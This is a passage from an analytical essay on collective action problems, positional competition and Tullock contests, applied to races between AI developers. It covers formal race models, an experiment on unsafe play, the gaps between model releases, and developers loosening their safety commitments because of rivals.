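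This theory helps explain two of the cases that Alexander classed as stagnation. One is corporate welfare, or government subsidies to companies. Alexander doubts that anyone defends it on principle, and blames competition between politicians, who would lose donors to their rivals if they cut it. Olson's theory adds a reason why the public doesn't organize against it. If a country of 330 million people gives a subsidy of $330 million to five firms, each firm gets $66 million and can profitably spend a good part of it on lobbyists. Each citizen pays $1, which is worth less to them than the afternoon it would take to write to Congress.

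Nintil objects that corporate welfare isn't a trap, because the companies and their employees want the money and many voters like helping farmers. This seems right if a trap requires that nobody ends up ahead, since the five firms clearly do. The firms have solved their collective action problem, while the taxpayers still have one. Politicians may be in a trap of their own, if all of them would rather do without the donors. Nintil also points out that farm subsidies "run wild" in Europe and the United States but not in New Zealand, so the incentives alone don't determine the outcome.

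Congress is a better example of a trap. Alexander complains that voters despise the institution but approve of their own representative, who serves the district at the country's expense. Suppose a project brings a district $6 million in benefits and costs $10 million, shared equally among all 435 districts. The district's own share is about $23,000, so its representative should fight for the project whatever the others do. If all 435 succeed, every district pays $10 million for $6 million of benefits, which makes this an n-person prisoner's dilemma. Nintil suspects that people simply like politicians from their own area more than an abstract assembly. That may explain some of the gap in approval, but it doesn't explain why the projects get built.

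### Weakest links and best shots

These examples all assume that contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that free riding depends heavily on this assumption. If each landowner on a low island builds the section of sea wall in front of their own land, the wall is a weakest-link good, because the lowest section determines how well everyone is protected from flooding. A vaccine is a best-shot good if several laboratories look for one and everyone can use the best, since only the most successful attempt counts.

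Weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding because an owner who builds a low dike is flooded along with everyone else. Building higher than the neighbours adds no protection, so each owner does best to match them, though nothing guarantees that they will all start high. With a best-shot good, everyone but the leader can stop contributing, and the leader contributes only as much as is worthwhile for the leader alone. Hirshleifer used this difference to explain why people are often so unselfish in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* reports later experiments in which people did free ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot ones.

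AI safety has parts of each kind. The political scientist Robert de Neufville and the risk researcher Seth Baum reviewed the literature on AI and collective action in 2021. According to de Neufville's summary, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), collective action problems differ in whether individual and group interests conflict, whether people can be kept from using the good, whether using it leaves less for others, and whether success depends on one actor or many. Blomquist and colleagues apply Hirshleifer's types directly, treating shared standards for safety assessment as combined effort, basic monitoring in every country as weakest-link, and a breakthrough in proving that software behaves correctly as best-shot.

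A breakthrough prevents accidents only if the least careful developer uses it, so a best-shot research problem can lead to a weakest-link adoption problem. Hirshleifer's result shouldn't reassure us here, because the islander who builds a low wall only saves bricks, whereas a developer that skimps on testing may also gain a lead over its rivals. Developers can also keep safety techniques secret, in which case the knowledge isn't a public good. They may have reason to, because research that helps people understand a model may also help a competitor build a stronger one, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox".

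*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models a threshold version of the problem, applied to voluntary ethics guidelines for AI research. An earlier survey had counted at least 84 such guidelines. In the model, researchers work in groups, following a norm takes part of each researcher's resources, and the group risks a loss if too few comply. Suppose a group has ten researchers, each with resources worth 1. Complying takes 0.1, and if fewer than five comply, everyone loses 0.5 on average. If exactly four others comply, a researcher who joins them keeps 0.9 and one who doesn't keeps 0.5. With any other number, joining only loses the researcher 0.1. The group can therefore settle with nobody complying or with exactly five, and neither a prisoner's dilemma nor any other row of Schelling's table quite describes this.

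LaCroix and Mohseni then simulated a hundred researchers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Depending on the values set in the model, defection took over, a mixture of compliance and defection could persist, or (rarely) everyone complied. Compliance did best when it took little sacrifice, when people thought the risk was high and when groups were small. Group size matters because a single person's choice is more likely to decide whether a small group succeeds, and hardly ever decides whether a huge one does.

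Olson's theory also suggests that a handful of large AI developers should find it easier to cooperate than the billions of people who bear the risk, because each developer can see what the others do and has much at stake. Nintil gives the encouraging example of PayPal and X.com, which competed so hard that many of PayPal's staff worked 100-hour weeks, until the two companies merged in 2000.

But the theory doesn't predict what the few will cooperate on. They could agree on testing, or lobby together against safety laws while each member of the public, like the taxpayers above, has too little reason to resist. Size also gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm than it might seem. A firm with a fifth of the market gets a fifth of the benefit of a tariff, but a developer with that share doesn't bear a fifth of the harm from a global catastrophe. LaCroix and Mohseni's result has a similar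 limit, because in their model a group that breaks the norm harms only itself. If one laboratory's accident can hurt everybody, splitting the field into small groups doesn't make anyone's caution decisive.

States may be better candidates for Olson's privileged group. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might pay for safety standards out of self-interest and thereby benefit others, though they warn that acting alone could also intensify a race. They also worry that calling safety a global public good makes everyone responsible for it and places too little responsibility on the leading developers.

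### Repeated play and unselfish motives

Nintil's general reply to Alexander is that real people escape these dilemmas all the time because they meet repeatedly and aren't completely selfish. Nintil suggests that lowering selfishness from 100% to 95% would nearly be enough to escape them.

A little concern for others may not be enough to make someone contribute. In the game with the pot, a dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the giver and $1.20 to the other three players. Someone who values a dollar to another player at 5 cents to themselves values the total return at 46 cents, so they keep the dollar. To contribute, they would have to value it at 50 cents or more. For the fish farmer, the threshold is about 30 cents. The threshold is much lower when the harm is very large relative to the cost of preventing it. If $100 million of extra testing would spare other people $10 billion in expected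 harm, a developer needs to weigh their losses at only 1% of its own.

That assumes the testing makes a difference. A developer who believes that a more careless rival would take its place may decide that getting there first is the kindest option, and will then race as hard as a selfish one. Good intentions can also fail because of mistaken judgment. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* reports nine experiments showing a bias that can lead even very altruistic people to make such problems worse. The bias affected elected policymakers as well as children.

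Repetition is the stronger half of the reply. The folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, holds that if players care enough about the future and can see what others have done, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than they could guarantee for themselves. Suppose the four players keep meeting, and each contributes everything until somebody doesn't, after which nobody contributes again. A cheat gains $6 at first by getting $22 instead of $16, then loses $6 in every later round by getting $10 instead of $16. If money later is as good as money now, cheating doesn't pay as long as each round has at least an even chance of leading to another.

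The same threat would work in the lake even if the chance of another month were only 30%. But it would require a thousand owners to ruin the lake because one filter had been off, perhaps by accident, and to refuse every proposal to start again. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation for generations. They tended to have clear boundaries, members who watched one another, and penalties that began small and grew with repeated offences. Taylor, in his introduction to *The Possibility of Cooperation*, calls the need for public goods the most persuasive argument for a state. Ostrom's communities are evidence that people can sometimes provide public goods without a state, but under conditions that many groups don't meet.

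Dasdan thinks AI development doesn't meet them either, because outsiders can't easily check what a developer is doing and because the folk theorem needs an infinite game. The second requirement is too strict, since a game with no known end is enough, and later versions of the theorem also allow for imperfect observation. Developers who release new models every few months do interact repeatedly, and each can study the others' products, though not everything that happened before release. Cooperation is harder to sustain on a system that developers expect to settle the race, because a developer that skips safety work on it has no later rounds to lose. An agreement that worked for ordinary releases could therefore fail when the stakes were highest.

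## Positional competition and contests

In Alexander's fish farm example, a filter on one farm helps every other farm on the lake. But in many of his other races, people compete for something that one person can gain only if someone else loses it, such as military superiority or a house near the best school. This is positional competition, in which the reward depends on one's rank or lead over others, so equal effort by everyone leaves their relative positions unchanged.

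### Goods that depend on rank

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) without quite defining it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Master paintings, beautiful landscapes and leadership jobs. Economic growth can produce enough washing machines for everyone, but not enough leadership jobs. People get positional goods according to their rank in something else, usually money or qualifications. If three good jobs attract twenty applicants, the three best qualified get them. If all twenty had spent another two years at university, there would still be only three jobs. Hirsch called this a zero-sum game, although all twenty applicants would have given up two years.

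Robert Frank calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with what other people have. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, describes two choices. In the first, most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. In the second, most would rather have four weeks of vacation where others have six than two weeks where others have one. Housing is therefore more positional than vacation time, and Frank expects people to buy too much housing and too little vacation time.

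According to *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004), a positional externality occurs when new purchases change the context in which people judge an existing positional good. If some job candidates start wearing custom-tailored suits, the others make a worse impression in the suits they already own. If all the candidates spend more, each has the same chance of getting the job as before.

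Positional harm differs from ordinary harm to third parties because it damages rivals' rank. If every fish farm halves its waste, the water gets cleaner, but if every candidate halves their spending on suits, the ranking stays the same and they gain only the money they save. No invention could let one candidate move up without another moving down. When a rival buys a better suit, a candidate's old suit would still cost the same but does less for its owner, so the harm isn't pecuniary.

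### The Tullock contest

The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simple model of such spending to study firms that lobby for privileges. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the many models that grew out of it. In the basic version, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending. If rival i spends xᵢ and all of them together spend X, rival i expects to gain

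(xᵢ / X) × V − xᵢ

One more dollar raises this rival's chance of winning by (X − xᵢ) / X². It is worth spending more until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

V × (X − xᵢ) / X² = 1

Equal rivals all spend the same amount x, so X = nx. Substituting this gives V(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Together they spend n times as much, or (n − 1)V / n. Here are the results for a prize of $100.

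| | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Each one's chance of winning | 50% | 10% |
| Each spends | $25 | $9 |
| All together spend | $50 | $90 |
| Each expects to gain | $25 | $1 |
| Each expects to gain if a rule caps spending at $1 each | $49 | $9 |

Under the cap, all the contestants would like to spend more, so each spends exactly $1. Their odds of winning don't change, and they save $48 in total if there are two of them, or $80 if there are ten.

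The contest is a trap but not a prisoner's dilemma, because the best amount to spend depends on what the others spend. Against a single rival, the best response is $9 if the rival spends $1, $25 if the rival spends $25, and nothing if the rival spends $100. No amount is best in every case, which is another reason to doubt Dasdan's claim that every such trap requires dominance.

Corchón also lets people decide whether to enter the contest. Suppose that anyone who stays out can earn $1 elsewhere. With fewer than ten contestants, each expects to gain more than $1 by competing, so people keep joining until there are ten. Together they spend $90 competing for the prize and give up $10 in other earnings, which uses up the prize's entire value and leaves nobody better off than if it had never existed.

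Unequal rivals may disagree about whether the contest is a trap. If the prize is worth $300 to one rival and $100 to the other, the first spends about $56, wins three times out of four and expects to gain about $169. That rival would expect to gain $150 if a coin toss decided the winner, and $149 if spending were capped at $1, which would make the odds equal. Corchón shows that the rival who values the prize more prefers the contest to a coin toss whenever the prize is worth more than about 2.4 times as much to them as to the other.

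### Three of Alexander's races

Alexander's arms race fits the model best, because equal cuts by two equal states work like the cap. But in the model somebody always wins a prize of fixed value, whereas weapons may deter an attack or, in a war, destroy what the two sides were fighting over. Frank adds that an arms race occurs only if rank matters more for weapons than for other things. If people minded having fewer cars than the neighbouring country as much as they minded having fewer tanks, the two concerns would offset each other.

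In the dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar bill, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. A bidder at 98 cents against 99 does better to bid $1 and break even than to stop and lose 98 cents. The other bidder then prefers to bid $1.01 and lose one cent instead of 99, and Alexander imagines someone eventually paying $10. Unlike in the Tullock contest, the highest bid wins for certain and bidders can keep answering each other. *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) proved that equilibrium spending in the Tullock contest never exceeds the prize on average. Anyone can stay out and lose nothing, so nobody enters expecting a loss. The same reasoning applies to the opening bids in a dollar auction, so a person who pays $10 for a dollar has probably made a mistake early on, even if every later bid was sensible.

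Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi's 2004 book describes the two-income trap, in which parents take a second job to outbid other parents for houses in good school districts, and all of them end up with the houses they would have had anyway. Frank (2024) remarks in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things we wish did not exist?* that half of all children still attend bottom-half schools.

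However, the parents' money isn't wasted the way money spent on a Tullock contest is. Whoever sells the house receives it and can buy things that the second earners helped to produce. A ban on second jobs would give buyers more time at home but leave sellers poorer. If school quality is fixed and the houses already exist, the harm is pecuniary, like the garment maker's, and the outcome may well be efficient. It may be inefficient if families build ever larger houses to keep up with one another, or if wealthier newcomers change the quality of the schools. Frank cites evidence that pupils do better when their classmates come from better-off homes.

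Frank also compared 181 American school districts, measuring inequality as the ratio of family income at the 95th percentile to median family income. Each one-point rise in this ratio went with a median house price about $38,000 higher, in a sample where the average was just under $125,000. Frank takes this as evidence of a cascade, in which the rich build bigger houses and the people just below them follow, and he says that conventional models predict no such link. But if one of two districts with the same median income has much richer people at the top, they can bid up the price of land there even if nobody cares about rank.

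### Envy and the size of the loss

The economist Donald Boudreaux, whom Frank quotes, accepts that people care about their relative standing but thinks policy should no more cater to this than to their prejudice against foreigners. Frank thinks the objection would fail even if positional concerns did come from envy, since bank robbers act out of greed and we still try to stop them. The analogy is poor because greed is the robber's motive, while the envy would belong to the people the policy protects. Frank's other, much better reply is that a candidate who envies nobody still needs to look better than the competition to get the job. He also suggests that it may be best to let people bear the purely psychological harms themselves, since they may get used to them.

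The size of the other costs is less clear. Frank concedes that dull parties and men's ties aren't worth regulating, but believes that positional arms races cause far larger losses than any other market failure. His main example is workplace safety, which workers give up for higher pay so they can bid for better houses. In 2001 he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein estimated that regulators who valued a life saved at $4 million should instead value it at between $4.7 million and $7 million. The estimate depends on treating the housing bids as wasteful, so it is open to the same doubt as the two-income trap.

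There is better evidence that people compare themselves with others. Frank cites a study in which women were 16 to 25 percent more likely to seek paid work if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband. But concern for rank doesn't prove much waste. *Positional preferences and efficiency in a dynamic economy* (Aronsson, Ghosh and Wendner, 2023) models a growing economy and identifies conditions under which concern for relative consumption and wealth causes no inefficiency.

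Kashdan and Klein (2006) object in *Assume the Positional* that Frank has to assume, among other things, that leisure and government activities are much less positional than private consumption. Schooling is an awkward case because Frank compares a good school to an interview suit, which is good only if better than others, yet lists public education among the nonpositional goods that deserve more money. Friedman points out in *Following Arguments Where They Lead* that if schooling is mostly positional, society spends far too much on it. Frank could answer that education also makes people more productive, but then someone would have to measure how much of each good's value is positional before deciding what to discourage.

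### Rat races and patent races

George Akerlof's 1976 rat race model shows how people can overwork even when there is no fixed prize. In a simplified version, half the workers in a town can produce $200 worth of goods a day and the other half $100, but employers can't tell them apart, so everyone works at a comfortable pace for $150. One employer then offers $165 for a faster pace. The extra fatigue is equivalent to losing $12 for an able worker and $20 for a less able one. Only the able workers accept, because the offer is worth $153 to them and $145 to the others, compared with the $150 they all earn now.

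With the able workers gone, the comfortable jobs pay only $100, so the less able now want the faster jobs too. Employers keep raising the pace until it costs a less able worker $100 and an able one $60. By then competition has pushed the pay for fast work up to $200. The able workers are left with $140, and the others stay at the comfortable pace for $100. Both groups are worse off than when everyone earned $150. Economists would class this as a problem of unequal information.

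Patent races are closer to the Tullock contest, except that the effort produces something useful. Suppose a laboratory has a 60% chance of developing a drug worth $100 million, and a second laboratory with the same chance is considering entering the race. If both succeed, each is equally likely to get the patent. The second laboratory raises the chance that somebody finds the drug from 60% to 84%, which is worth $24 million. But its chance of getting the patent is 42%, which is worth $42 million. The other $18 million comes from the first laboratory, whose chance falls from 60% to 42%. If the research costs $30 million, the second laboratory will enter even though its contribution is worth only $24 million.

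Glenn Loury showed in 1979 that firms in a patent race each spend more than is efficient when the patent is worth as much to the winner as the invention is to society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1980 that an industry can spend too much in total on duplicated research even when each firm spends too little.

In a 1986 paper on firms entering a market, Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston called this effect business stealing. It can make a new bakery wasteful. Suppose the bakery spends $50,000 a year on rent and ovens and earns $60,000 before those costs, but $45,000 of that would otherwise have been the old bakery's profit. The remaining $15,000, plus $20,000 that customers gain from lower prices and a shorter walk, gives the town a gain of $35,000 for $50,000 of spending. This can happen only if the old bakery was charging more than it cost to bake another loaf. Under perfect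 competition, the last customer brings in no profit, so losing one does no damage.

### What outsiders gain

Contests support the classification claim. Suppose two rivals each spend $25 on a $100 prize. If one spends another dollar, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point and the other's falls by the same amount, which costs the other $1 in expected winnings. This harm doesn't work through prices, and the rival who causes it pays no compensation, so it is an externality by Baumol and Oates's definition.

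Contests also affect people outside them. If the two rivals spend their $50 on lobbying that only affects who wins, society loses all of it. If they spend it on research and each dollar is worth $1.50 to outsiders, society gains $25. The $1 cap would then save the rivals $48 and cost everyone else $72. Corchón notes that someone concerned with social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidize research contests. The efficient amount of competition is therefore often more than zero, and an agreement that frees competitors from a trap may harm everybody else, as a cartel does.

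McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, make a similar point about luxuries. The Model T cost $850 in 1909, when its buyers were mostly wealthy, and about $260 by 1924, when nearly half of American households owned one. If early buyers pay for the experiments that make a product cheap, a tax on their spending could hurt people who can't yet afford the product. In a reply they quote, Frank says that taxing consumption would move money into investment, so innovation wouldn't fall. That may be true of research in general, but firms might not develop the same products without wealthy customers to try them.

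Races between AI developers affect outsiders, including customers who benefit from faster progress and people who bear its risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) builds on the patent race models to compare laboratories that race with laboratories that coordinate, but it defines coordination as whatever is best for the laboratories. The best pace for everyone could be faster or slower than the coordinated pace.

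## Winner-take-all races between AI developers

A company that loses a patent race has wasted its research budget, but one that loses a race to build advanced AI could fare much worse, because a winner that cut corners might cause a catastrophe that ruins the losers too. AI developers therefore compete for a prize and also endanger one another. Either the competition or the danger they impose on each other could make them move too fast, and researchers have built a few formal models to separate the two effects.

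### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model of such a race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − e if a rival's does, so e (for "enmity") measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

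Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, even its own, and that all of them choose the same s. One team considers cutting its safety by a small amount d. This raises its chance of winning by d/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it d/n. The gain and the loss balance when

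s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More rivals make each team less careful, because a team that rarely wins rarely suffers from its own recklessness.

Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated how the risk of disaster changes when teams know more. Here are the risks when e is 1 and µ is 2, which means the widest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

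| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If all capabilities are public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up allows, and that lead is often small. More information and more teams do not always increase the risk, however. When teams care less about losing and capability matters little, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own. If teams know only their own capability and it matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, since the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

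When e is 0, every team chooses complete safety. Teams in this model have no reason to finish early except to win the prize. Real developers have another reason, since even a company without rivals would rather earn its profits sooner.

### Adding shared danger

Gan builds that reason into a model of three labs going through a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to research on stronger models, 5% to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A lab that puts half of its computing power into research on stronger models finishes in 18 months. Because computing power doubles every six months, a lab that puts in a quarter still finishes in 22 months.

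Danger rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as the labs learn more about safety. A slower lab has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it spends longer at that level. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is usually larger, because a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab is worth something, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership.

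How far the labs slow down depends on V, which Gan calls the value of a month. V is how much danger one more month of delay would remove if every lab took it. If V is 1%, the extra month makes survival about 1% more likely, for instance raising its probability from 50% to 50.5%. In Gan's main case, V is high when the labs are going fast and falls as they slow down.

Suppose first that a common rule slows all the labs equally. Each month of delay costs them r, the monthly discount rate, because all their income arrives a month later. Gan sets r at 0.25%, or 3% a year. The labs do best to keep slowing down until

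V = r

Now suppose that each lab decides alone and a lottery awards the prize, so there is no contest. A lab that delays by a month still loses r, but it removes only its own part of the danger, which is V/N if there are N labs. It therefore slows down until V/N = r, or

V = Nr

For three labs this is 0.75%.

In a real race, delay also worsens a lab's odds of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ). Gan uses κ = 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If each surviving lab is worth $100 billion and the prize is another $300 billion, the proportions Gan assumes, a lab with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect $200 billion. A month's delay lowers that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which costs the lab $5 billion, or 2.5% of what it expects.

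In symbols, this cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn together (here one half). The lab slows down until V/N equals r plus this cost. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

which comes to about 8.3%. Racing labs thus refuse a further month of delay that would raise everyone's chance of survival from 25% to about 27%.

The table shows where the labs end up under each rule. It adds a case in which they compete for the prize but each counts all the danger it creates, including the danger to its rivals.

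| | V when labs stop slowing down | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest, all danger counted | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

As in the older model, more rivals mean more risk. Two racing labs would take 28 months at a risk of 53%, while four would take 15 months at a risk of 81%. In the main version, Gan assumes that each lab accounts for a smaller share of the risk when there are more labs. If each lab adds a fixed amount instead, each may slow down as more labs join, but the total risk still rises with every lab up to the fifth.

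Labs also offset some of the benefit of better safety research by going faster. If safety research were 25% more productive and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But they would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

### How much is the prize to blame?

Coordination lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, a drop of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63 points, so the contest seems to account for 91% of that drop. But if we first make each lab count all the danger it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by only 27 more points, or 39% of the 69-point drop.

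The two figures differ because the forces multiply each other. Racing labs require 33 times as much from a month of delay as labs under a common rule (8.25% against 0.25%). Ignoring the danger to the other two labs multiplies the requirement by 3, and the prize multiplies it by 11. Asking how much of the risk is due to the prize is therefore a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Gan also gives the average of the two figures, 65%, but averaging doesn't make the question better defined.

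A more serious problem is that Gan assumes the race. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research. Nobody has measured κ, and Gan chose the value that makes racing labs choose that 50% share. If κ were half as large, they would put 8% of their computing power into research and the risk would be 49%.

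So the model shows that if labs face a danger this large and still go this fast, impatience and indifference to their rivals' losses can't be the whole explanation, because those two would justify stopping only at 0.75%. In the model, the rest has to come from the contest, which is the only other force. The model doesn't show that competition makes AI development this fast in reality.

Labs might also move fast because they believe the danger is smaller. If going at full speed carries a 25% risk, the contest accounts for 69% or 20% of the difference, depending on which of the two explanations is counted first. If the risk is below about 12%, labs would devote half of their computing power to research even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%, although those also cover slower futures and so should be lower than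 an estimate for a rapid takeoff. An executive who shares the researchers' view might hurry even without rivals.

Both forces are externalities in Baumol and Oates's sense. A lab that speeds up makes a catastrophe more likely for the other two and lowers their odds of winning, and it compensates them for neither. In a real market, some of the second harm would be pecuniary, like the old bakery's lost customers, because buyers gain when a better product arrives early. Gan's model leaves out buyers. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the industry, which is another externality and probably the largest. Labs under the common rule accept a 6% risk because they themselves would lose more by waiting longer than they would gain from the extra safety.

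This is good evidence for the classification claim. An AI race of this kind consists of familiar failures that reinforce each other unusually strongly.

### People in an artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they can win by taking risks. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them up and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, and tied players split it.

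Anyone who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

In a nine-round race, which is the average length, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does can expect about 99, and the rival about 9. But if both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7, which makes this race a multipolar trap. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each, slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so that race isn't a trap.

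Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added a 10% group, which behaved differently from the others, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. A figure caption reports less Unsafe play at 10%, while the regressions and the accompanying theory point to more.

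In analyses that the researchers had not planned, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 people, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Their odds of choosing it more than doubled in the simpler regressions. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a regression that allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but even this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything, perhaps because they had got ahead by taking risks.

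Players in the experiment compete, but a setback hurts only the player who suffers it, so they share no danger. The experiment therefore shows that people will take large risks with their own winnings in a race, which is relevant to developers who would be among the victims of their own accidents. It can't show that competition caused the risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and Unsafe paid more in each round anyway. A comparison group of people playing alone would have helped to test this.

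### Does the winner take all?

People who expect a winner-take-all race usually argue that AI speeds up AI research. A developer with a slightly better system can use it to build the next one sooner, so a small lead grows. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think AI coding agents' work for developers arguably already shows the early stages of this process. They say it could give one country a decisive advantage, for instance by letting it find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines. They also report opposing views that countermeasures would defeat such attacks and that spies would soon erase any lead. Dasdan, who otherwise treats AI as a likely winner-take-all race, allows that independent discovery could also erase a lead.

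So far, rivals have stayed close behind the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models that anyone can download with the best models that companies sell access to. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Several prominent downloadable models since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

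Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap for 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions, which suggests that some models do better on public tests than their general ability warrants.

The leading companies are also close to one another. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists scores from October 2026 for the best models from Anthropic (58), Moonshot (55), OpenAI (53) and Google (53). We would not expect four companies to be this close if one company's early lead had settled the market.

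These comparisons cover only models that the public can use, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A hidden lead matters because rivals can't respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this problem in its model of when developers can agree to slow down.

A gap of three months could also matter much more later. In Gan's scenario, the labs need about 15 months to get halfway through the takeoff period and only three more to finish it. A rival three months behind would still be at the halfway point when the leader's system overtook human scientists in every field. But followers can catch up in less time than the gap if they learn from the leader's discoveries. *Agreements Have a Clock (2026)*, a companion paper by Gan, therefore distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from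 how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. Raschka's figure measures the first, but a developer needs the second to know how much time it can spend on safety without losing its lead.

A race can be dangerous even if the winner doesn't take everything. With Gan's value of κ, a three-month lead over two equal rivals raises a lab's probability of winning the prize from 33% to 39%, and that is enough to produce the 75% risk. The size of the prize matters more. If it were a quarter, instead of half, of what the labs could earn together, racing labs would use about 8% of their computing power for research and the risk would be 49%. Fast followers probably shrink the prize, since a company can't charge much for a lead that customers expect to vanish in a few months.

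Developers' beliefs about the prize may matter more than its true size. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* argues that if companies believe the first to build human-level AI will control the future, they will spend accordingly, and that it largely doesn't matter whether they are right. That is correct about how fast they will go, but the truth still matters for the remedy, because mistaken developers might slow down if somebody corrected them.

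### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

The clearest documented case of a developer loosening a safety commitment because of its rivals is Anthropic's. In 2023 the company published the first framework of its kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised in that framework to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that unconditional promise in February and describes the change as "driven by a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. An executive gave *TIME* a similar reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,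 saying that it made no sense to bind the company alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

This is strong evidence that the company expected competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that the pressure had already forced it to act, because the policy says that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Rivalry also wasn't the only reason for the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical account of the change, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for it inside the company, considered the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake in any case. A company that wants more freedom also has a motive to blame its competitors.

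OpenAI made its safety standards depend on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* also cites a growing number of press reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

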